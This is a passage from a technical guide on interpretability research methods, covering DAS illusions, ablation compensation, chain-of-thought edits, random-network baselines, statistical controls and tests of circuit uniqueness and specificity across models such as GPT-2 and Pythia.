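| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Position along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | Switches |

The last row follows from the patching formula:

$$h_{\text{base}} + \big[v^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

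The two prompts differ only in the first coordinate, but the diagonal patch spreads that difference over both coordinates. The model then behaves as if the researcher had changed its record of the name order, although the model never uses that record.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the indirect object. In an MLP block that the known circuit doesn't use, DAS still found a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names. The block's 3,072 neurons feed into a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on later layers. To test the direction, they removed the part of it in this null space and patched along the rest. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the average preference for that name, and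 a larger reduction reverses it.

| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream after the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part of the direction, which later layers cannot read, whereas removing the disconnected part in the residual stream makes little difference. The comparison isn't exact, because every direction in the residual stream can be read by at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction there as disconnected if it did not affect the queries of the three name mover heads.

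They also replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with a stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what the block has learned. They expect similar directions wherever an unused MLP block lies between two components that pass information through the residual stream. This may also explain why edits that change a stored fact can work in layers that don't appear to store it.

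Several of the researchers behind DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that nothing prevents natural activations from having a component in the null space of the next matrix. A direction the model uses may therefore have a large disconnected part, and a test that removes this part could wrongly reject the direction.

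Wu and colleagues use a tiny network from Makelov and colleagues as their example. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, then doubles the second and adds the third, so its output is $x$. Only the third value carries the signal to the output. Copying that value from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but Wu and colleagues calculate that the output would be only 1.8 after removing the direction's disconnected part.

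After this calculation, the remaining direction is less than half its original length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and after rescaling, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy worse, but rescaling removes the discrepancy. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, so it doesn't help Makelov and colleagues here either. The network's output depends on only one combination of its hidden values, so this example can't show whether the test is reliable. The more general point, that real representations can extend into the null space, still holds.

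Wu and colleagues also question Makelov and colleagues' experiments. The direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of swaps, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. When they reran the experiment, DAS scored about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because three components with effects of that size could together reverse the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might just insert the second fact's answer, so researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

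The patch of the whole MLP block is better evidence than the null-space test. If later layers got the order of the names from this block, replacing all of its activity should have moved the answer the same way the DAS patch did, but it moved the answer slightly the other way. The block could still contain two signals that normally cancel out, with the DAS patch changing only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't rule it out. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all the information at a token position has to pass through, and checking any direction by more than its effect on the output.

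### Components that compensate for an ablation

After an ablation, other components may take over, as the backups for GPT-2 small's name movers do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They compared two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's preferred token:

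- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit, with all other components held fixed.
- The total effect is how much the logit falls when the researcher removes the layer's output and lets later layers respond.

The total effect should normally be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation by adding up how much the direct effects of later components changed:

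$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later components } c} \left(\mathrm{DE}_c^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_c^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if a layer normally adds 2.0 to the logit, the later layers would restore 1.4, so ablating that layer would lower the logit by only 0.6. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches components off and had been proposed as the reason models learn backups.

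Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's logit but lowered it less after the ablation. Only the attention layer is a backup in the usual sense. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separated these sources in GPT-2 XL. Removing ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more to the right answer.

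The opposition may exist before anyone intervenes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes some apparent backup heads as counterweights, which already oppose the removed heads in the intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer's output partly reversed the previous layer's on ordinary text, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This correction grew when the previous layer contributed more. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs extreme strengths, which make unnatural activations more likely.

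A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused. Researchers should also measure the component's direct effect in the intact model and remove it together with its likely backups. They can find the backups by removing the main heads first and then testing the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this on GPT-2 small's eight known backup heads. When it scored each head by removing it from the intact model, the known backups barely stood out from the other heads, with an AUROC of 0.60. When it removed the main heads, called name movers, before scoring the others, the AUROC rose to 0.94.

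### Edits to written reasoning

Compensation can change more than the size of an effect. In the Brown University study *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to add three-digit numbers step by step, then changed one number in the written working. For example, if the model had written 511 as an intermediate sum and was about to add 30, they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether it wrote 641 or the original 541.

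Across five kinds of step, the next result followed the edit only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model just had to copy the final sum, it gave the original number about half the time. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of a sample of 60 cases and carried the error through to the answer in only 3%. In another 23%, it reached the right answer by inventing an extra step or disregarding the faulty one. The model might therefore rely on a step in an ordinary run and stop relying on it because the edit made it wrong, so the low rate of following edits doesn't show that the model mostly ignores its written reasoning.

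To test this, Kang and colleagues changed the activations at different layers instead of changing the text. For the second addition in the working, patches in layers 5 to 19 tended to produce the result that followed from the changed number. Earlier and later patches mostly left the original result unchanged. They suggest that the early layers check the working for errors, so a patch after those layers avoids the check. A patch in the last layers comes too late to affect the answer.

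They also fixed the model's attention weights to those from unedited runs on other problems, so it couldn't shift attention away from the changed number. As a control, they repeated this with weights from edited runs, to separate the effect of normal attention from the effect of fixing attention at all. They conclude that a step's apparent role depends on the intervention used to test it.

The result is clearest for one step of an easy task, and the pattern was weaker in most of the other steps that showed it. A patch at layer 10 also leaves the old number in the early layers and puts the new one in the later layers. No text would produce this combination, so some of the difference between layers could come from unnatural activations. Even so, an edit that the model can detect as an error is a poor test of how it behaves when there is no error.

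### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "active" regions in its brain. They had tested so many regions that some appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. When the model processed 300 film reviews, several of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, passing the usual 5% threshold, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

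Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe is a harder case because each word still produces its own pattern in random layers, so a probe can learn which patterns go with positive reviews. The right baseline for a probe on a trained model is therefore the accuracy of a probe trained on a random model, not chance.

Feature labels have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. A standard automatic score of how well a label describes a feature was similar for trained and randomised models. Other methods do distinguish trained models from randomised ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in randomised versions of three open models and found none in two and 11 in the third.

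For causal methods, the control has to include the search, since DAS can succeed even in an untrained network. Rozner and Shain (2026) note in *Perturbation* that on one language benchmark that subtracts control-task scores, DAS was less selective on average than taking the difference between two classes' average activations.

Their alternative is to train a model on a single altered example and see which other examples change. For instance, they train it to replace "taller" with "tall" in one sentence, then check whether the change spreads more to other comparatives than to nouns such as "teacher". This separated the two uses of "-er" with an AUROC of 0.89 in a trained RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, and 0.52, close to chance, in an untrained copy. The method passes the control that DAS fails. However, it only shows which examples share a representation and doesn't locate that representation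 in the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation $e$ is a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions $q$ about the network, such as what it will output after a particular swap. Its error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\big]$$

where $D$ measures the disagreement between the two answers. If the questions are interchange interventions and $D$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, then IIA is simply $1 - L(e)$. Researchers have to say which questions they chose, which explanations they considered and how they measured error. They should then report how much the result varies and whether a different explanation, such as another circuit, fits equally well.

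They should also test the explanation against specific alternatives. A fully random network tests whether training mattered at all, while resetting one block tests whether that block's learned weights mattered. Shuffled labels test whether the method would find a pattern in any set of labels. If a researcher runs $B$ random versions, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

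Twenty versions are therefore enough to reach $1/21$, or 0.048, if none of them matches the real result.

This matters even to researchers who judge methods by their usefulness, because a high score on a practical task can also come from a poor baseline. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. It also describes beating a random network as a low bar. A wrong explanation can pass if it describes something the trained network contains but doesn't use for the answer.

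### A set of controls

The table lists the controls in a practical order, starting with the cheapest.

| Control | How to do it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Empty patch | Replace an activation with itself | An error in the code, if the output changes |
| Random directions | Use the same length, layer and token position | An effect that any push of that size would have |
| Unrelated learned direction | Use a direction found for another task | An effect that many learned directions share |
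| Random components | Match their number, type, layers and size of output | Damage that any removal of that size would cause |
| Whole-component patch | Replace everything the component computes | A dormant pathway |
| Joint ablation | Remove likely backups as well | A used component that looks unused |
| Held-out prompts | Change the names, topics and templates | A direction fitted to particular examples |
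| Untrained network | Repeat the whole search, including any training | Structure that the method itself supplies |

The choice of random directions matters. A completely random direction has the right length but usually points where natural activations hardly vary. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore adds two stricter versions. One draws random directions from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. The other starts from the difference $d_i$ between each pair of contrasting prompts and flips the signs at random:

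$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

Shuffling the class labels keeps the examples and the method but removes the consistent difference between the two classes. Some of the resulting directions may still point partly along the original one by chance, so researchers need to check for this.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used a third approach, comparing the real steering direction with random directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. Across 109 settings, real steering shifted the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale. The shift stayed near zero for these matched controls, as it did for random directions of equal length and for directions from shuffled labels.

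Even if a steering direction has a clearly larger effect than random directions, that effect may not be specific to one task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering direction for the target task had an effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, but a direction for a different task had an effect of 0.665. A researcher who had compared the target task's direction only with random ones might have concluded that it carried information about that task.

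Ablations need equally careful matched controls, because removing ten highly active features does more damage than removing ten weak ones. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the comparison set until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as large as that of the tested features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also matches how the features are spread across layers, because the same change can have different effects early and late in the model.

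It helps to choose the controls before seeing the results. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) ran 38 versions of every patch: the real one, one with the wrong operation, 32 random directions and four empty patches. It rejected any set in which a control's length differed at all from the real patch's.

Correcting for many tests can require far more random runs than this. A researcher who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at the 5% level should expect about seven false positives even if no head matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Reaching that threshold takes at least 2,879 random versions per head, by the formula for $p$. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.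 Researchers can also reduce the number of runs by searching all the heads on one set of prompts and testing only the best five on another. The Bonferroni threshold for each of the five is then 0.01, which 99 random versions per head can reach.

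## Check whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient, consistent, specific and unique

Comparisons with random components and untrained networks help show that a circuit's effect is real. They don't show that the circuit describes how the model handles the task in general, or that it is specific to that task. A different circuit might also pass the same tests. The table lists five properties that researchers can check separately.

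| Property | Test | Use of a circuit that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Remove the circuit. The behaviour should suffer more than after removing a random set of the same size and type | It may still describe one of several routes to the answer |
| Sufficient | Remove everything else. The behaviour should remain | It may still contain a component worth monitoring or disabling |
| Consistent | Find a circuit for each example. The same parts should recur | It can still explain the examples on which researchers found it |
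| Specific | Remove other tasks' circuits. They should do less damage to this task | It can still reveal machinery that many tasks share |
| Unique | Search for other circuits that pass the same tests. There should be none | It can still predict the effects of interventions |

The full model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so those two properties mean little for a circuit that contains most of the model. Researchers therefore often also require that the circuit contain nothing superfluous.

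### How well-known circuits do in formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the better score. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the requirement is $|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}| < 0.1$.
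- **Independence.** Once the researcher removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To obtain useless connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the new connections.

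They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belonged to transformers built from known programs, like the one that Miller and colleagues used. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit names the next variable in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

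| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two known programs | Built from the programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every sentence would fail, even though it nearly matched the model. A circuit with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant violation, and it is less likely to find one when there are few examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a bad circuit.

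The minimality results are easier to use. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful. Both circuits are therefore better treated as shortlists of important connections than as finished diagrams.

Two looser tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This rules out luck, but outperforming such large circuits is easier than it sounds because a random circuit of that size will usually lack some of the connections that matter.

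In the looser test of necessity, Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a matched prompt. On these two tasks, replacing everything in the model did less damage than replacing only the circuit. A likely reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal response to the second prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence by itself that the circuit is a good one.

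### Which components recur across examples

Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, naming the indirect object, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They looked for circuits in five open models of two to four billion parameters, using both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), the two approximations to activation patching described earlier.

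For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's attention heads and MLP blocks by importance and kept the top 10%. This gave one circuit $C_i$ per example. The task's circuit, $S_P$, contains every component that appears in at least a share $P$ of the examples' circuits. Their measure of consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

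With $P$ at 50%, median reuse for EAP-IG was 88.6%. If each example's circuit were an independent random tenth of the model, almost no component would appear in at least half of the circuits, and reuse would be close to zero. Reuse depends on the threshold, though, and components that appeared in every example's circuit covered only 38.5% of a circuit on average.

They then set the task circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They compared the result with that of removing a matched random set from outside the circuit:

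$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose the model is always right when intact, right 80% of the time without the random set, and right 30% of the time without the circuit. Necessity is then 0.5. In the experiments, necessity averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits but only 0.11 for those from relevance patching.

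Necessity was low for the logic task even though the same components kept recurring. This may be partly because some models could barely do the task. One was right 57% of the time, and guessing between "true" and "false" would be right about half the time, so its accuracy could not drop much before reaching chance.

### Whether those components belong to the task

A component can recur on every addition problem because the model needs it for everything. To test for this, Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for $A$ is

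$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that removing other tasks' circuits hurts performance on a task as much as removing its own. Li and Subramani also repeated the whole study with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks. This raised the number of parts per model from 234–1,188 to about 229,000–350,000.

| Parts of the circuit | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
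|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components are consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse is true of circuits made of neurons. The pattern held whether they replaced activations with zeros or with averages.

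The make-up of the circuits explains much of the result for whole components. The smallest models in the study, two versions of Gemma 2, have 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A 10% circuit contains about 23 components, and MLP blocks made up 93.5% of EAP-IG's circuits in one version and 98.5% in the other, so the circuit for almost any task included most of the model's MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18. Few MLP blocks are also left outside the circuit to form a matching random set, so the necessity scores for these two models warrant some caution.

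In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads put 7.9 times as much attention on the marker at the start of the text as on the prompt. This pattern is common and isn't specific to any task.

EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which may also help explain why its circuits for different tasks overlap by 56%, while the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by only 23%. A researcher who used a different method for each task could mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the tasks' mechanisms.

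To argue from high overlap that two tasks share an algorithm, researchers also need to show that unrelated tasks overlap much less. Earlier researchers found that GPT-2 Medium uses 78% of the same attention heads to name the indirect object as to name the colour of an object, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so overlap may show only that some components are necessary for nearly every task.

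Components that belong to only one of two tasks' circuits might still be specific to that task. Li and Subramani tested this with stricter circuits, which contained only the components that appeared in every example. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components damaged the other tasks about as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so whole components can be fairly specific to a task in at least this case.

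A non-specific circuit is still a reasonable guide to which parts of a model not to change, but it is a poor guide for editing, because changing the weights of an MLP block to correct one fact could affect everything else that depends on the block. Li and Subramani note that this concern applies less directly to interventions that change one direction in the activations and leave the component in place.

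The study is limited to tasks with short answers, and larger models may have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Different circuits that do the same job

The low agreement between methods could mean that one of them is wrong, or that both circuits are valid. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the second possibility with a single method, changing only how common the words in the prompts were.

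In their main task, the model has to copy a word from a repeated sequence. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The words' meanings don't matter, so the same procedure works for rare and common words. They sorted words into four bands by how often they appeared in the training data, and added a mixed set that followed natural frequencies. They ran three searches for each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

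The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, the connections that seemed special to one band helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that the models could use internal representations from one band in place of those from another. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for the difference between circuits, which misleadingly suggests that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

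Finding no difference could also mean that the tests can't detect one, so the researchers needed a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six of the trained models, removing components directly confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The same search and transfer tests then correctly found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

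The control makes the negative result much more convincing, but the tests could reliably detect a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The circuits also did not distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component, so the models could still treat rare words differently in those respects. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

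The circuits varied even when Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search within one band. The search tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. When two connections can do the same job, it can remove either one but not both, and a small change in the prompts may decide which one stays. This redundancy also explains how different circuits can each seem necessary. In the runs used to set circuit size, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero. A circuit will pass that test if it contains the connections that the circuits share, even if many of its other connections are optional.

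Researchers can hide this variation by including connections outside the circuit when they test it. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 200 later components, and the circuit includes three of those connections. A test that keeps all 200 tests a much larger circuit. This practice caused the accuracy inflation of up to 85 percentage points mentioned earlier. It also makes different circuits look more alike, because the extra connections supply what each one lacks. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the selected connections and keeping those that a majority of repeated searches select.

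Repeated searches sometimes find similar circuits. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit that makes a model predict a person after "The victim was examined by the" but a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". They ran EAP-IG on three samples of such sentences in each of four models. The circuits from different samples overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0, and their faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points above that of random connections.

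The greater stability may be because EAP-IG scores all connections separately and averages over many examples, so an early choice can't affect later ones. All the sentences also followed one template. The circuits transferred only partially to related tasks about animate and inanimate things, so a reproducible search is weak evidence of a general mechanism. It isn't evidence of uniqueness, because a method can make the same choice between two equally good connections every time.

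### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true.

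There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For instance:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

An explanation of the network should specify which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out. Méloux and colleagues searched for such explanations using both of the usual methods.

They first ran every possible subset of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Then, for each circuit, they listed the ways to label its neurons with logical operations that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

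Second, they started with an algorithm and searched for the neurons that implemented it. They tried only two algorithms, but found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had at least one such match.

These counts probably overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations, since adding an unnecessary connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, which is counted separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could expose an incorrect explanation. Language tasks have far more possible inputs, but there are also far more parts of a language model that could be included in a circuit.

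When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits that could explain it rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one such circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its small final layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, so any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue in at least that many ways. This result and the variation that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models make it unlikely that non-uniqueness occurs only in toy networks.

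Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, because several circuits may be equally small. Méloux and colleagues also see little reason to dismiss a quite different explanation just because it has one extra node. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving each component out.

### What "the circuit for this task" can mean

If many circuits pass, "the circuit for this task" is misleading. It is more accurate to specify the method, prompts, parts and test, as in "a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG found on 1,000 addition problems, and whose removal reduces accuracy by X points more than removing random components does". This wording is clumsy, but readers can see which choices might have produced a different circuit.

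Whether uniqueness matters depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour only needs an intervention that works, even if another would have worked as well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

Uniqueness matters much more for claims about what a model doesn't do. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that is sufficient to reproduce a model's loan decisions and contains no information about the applicant's gender. Another sufficient circuit might contain that information, and the full model might use both circuits. To support the claim that gender has no effect, the auditor would have to change the gender information throughout the model and check whether the decisions change.

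### Components, neurons or features

Many researchers stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They turned instead to the features learned by sparse autoencoders. In autumn 2026, several studies argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too soon.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer contained almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. After later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He presents his wider claim about neural networks as a working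 hypothesis.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role. From a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The comparison was with random text, though, which makes the task easier than distinguishing closely related passages.

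inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is readable, a complete explanation of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow.

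*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

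That example suggests why circuits of neurons seldom recur. A neuron that promotes "John" is useful when the answer is John and irrelevant when it is Mary, even if the model follows the same steps both times. Li and Subramani found more reuse of neurons in the logic and colour tasks, which have few possible answers and repetitive questions. This fits the explanation, which nobody has tested directly. If it is right, researchers should look for consistency in the neurons' roles, such as "promotes the name that appeared once", and expect the individual neurons to vary.

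Learned features don't clearly avoid the trade-off. In the one model where Li and Subramani tested them, features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Features also require a trained dictionary for every layer, and extending the test to the other four models would have taken 108 dictionaries. Neurons need no extra training, but Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

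The best unit for describing a circuit depends partly on the task. Removing the neurons selected for naming the indirect object didn't change accuracy on that task. This is less surprising given that the circuit Wang and colleagues found for it consists of attention heads, which a search of only MLP neurons can't find. Attention heads suit claims about how information moves between words, while neurons or features are better for claims about which fact the model retrieves. For a task that involves both, Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit could be defined as a loose set of parts that varies with the input. That definition would be testable only if researchers said in advance which parts should change from one input to the next.

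## Repeat the tests on varied prompts and natural text

If a circuit's parts can change from one input to the next, researchers need to know which changes to the input matter. It helps to change the original prompts one step at a time, because a failure after one change has fewer possible causes than a failure after several. The table gives a workable order for these changes.

| Inputs | What stays the same | Comparison input | How to score the result |
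|---|---|---|---|
| New words in the same template | Word order, token positions and the task | The same sentence with one word changed | The original measure, including its worst cases |
| New templates | The task and the type of answer | A matched pair written in the new template | The old circuit against one found on the new template |
| Added distractors | The words that determine the answer | A pair in which both sentences contain the distractor | Separately for each type and position of distractor |
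| Sentences from ordinary text | The choice the model has to make | The same sentence with one word edited by hand | The original measure, plus the share of sentences that allowed an edit |
| User requests | Only the behaviour of interest | The request without its key cue, or a request that produces the opposite behaviour | The probability of a whole answer, or ratings of new answers |

At each step, researchers should first check that the model still performs the task, because a circuit can't reproduce a behaviour that the model no longer shows.

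### New words in the same template

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) applied most of these steps to one circuit. The circuit helps Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". It is unusually small. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, one attention head carries this information to the last token, and eight neurons there make the matching verb more or less likely.

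Their measure, $G$, is the average log-probability of the verb that fits the original sentence minus that of the other verb. It was 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners, in which the subject had the opposite number. When Yao and colleagues gave the circuit its activations from the partner sentence, $G$ fell to −2.29. They define sufficiency as the share of the full change that this swap produces:

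$$\frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{partner}}} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = 0.83$$

Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced $G$ to 0.76, which gives a necessity of $(3.48 - 0.76)/3.48$, or 78%. The rest of the model keeps running in both tests, so a sufficiency of 83% means that the circuit can change the verb, not that it could choose the verb alone.

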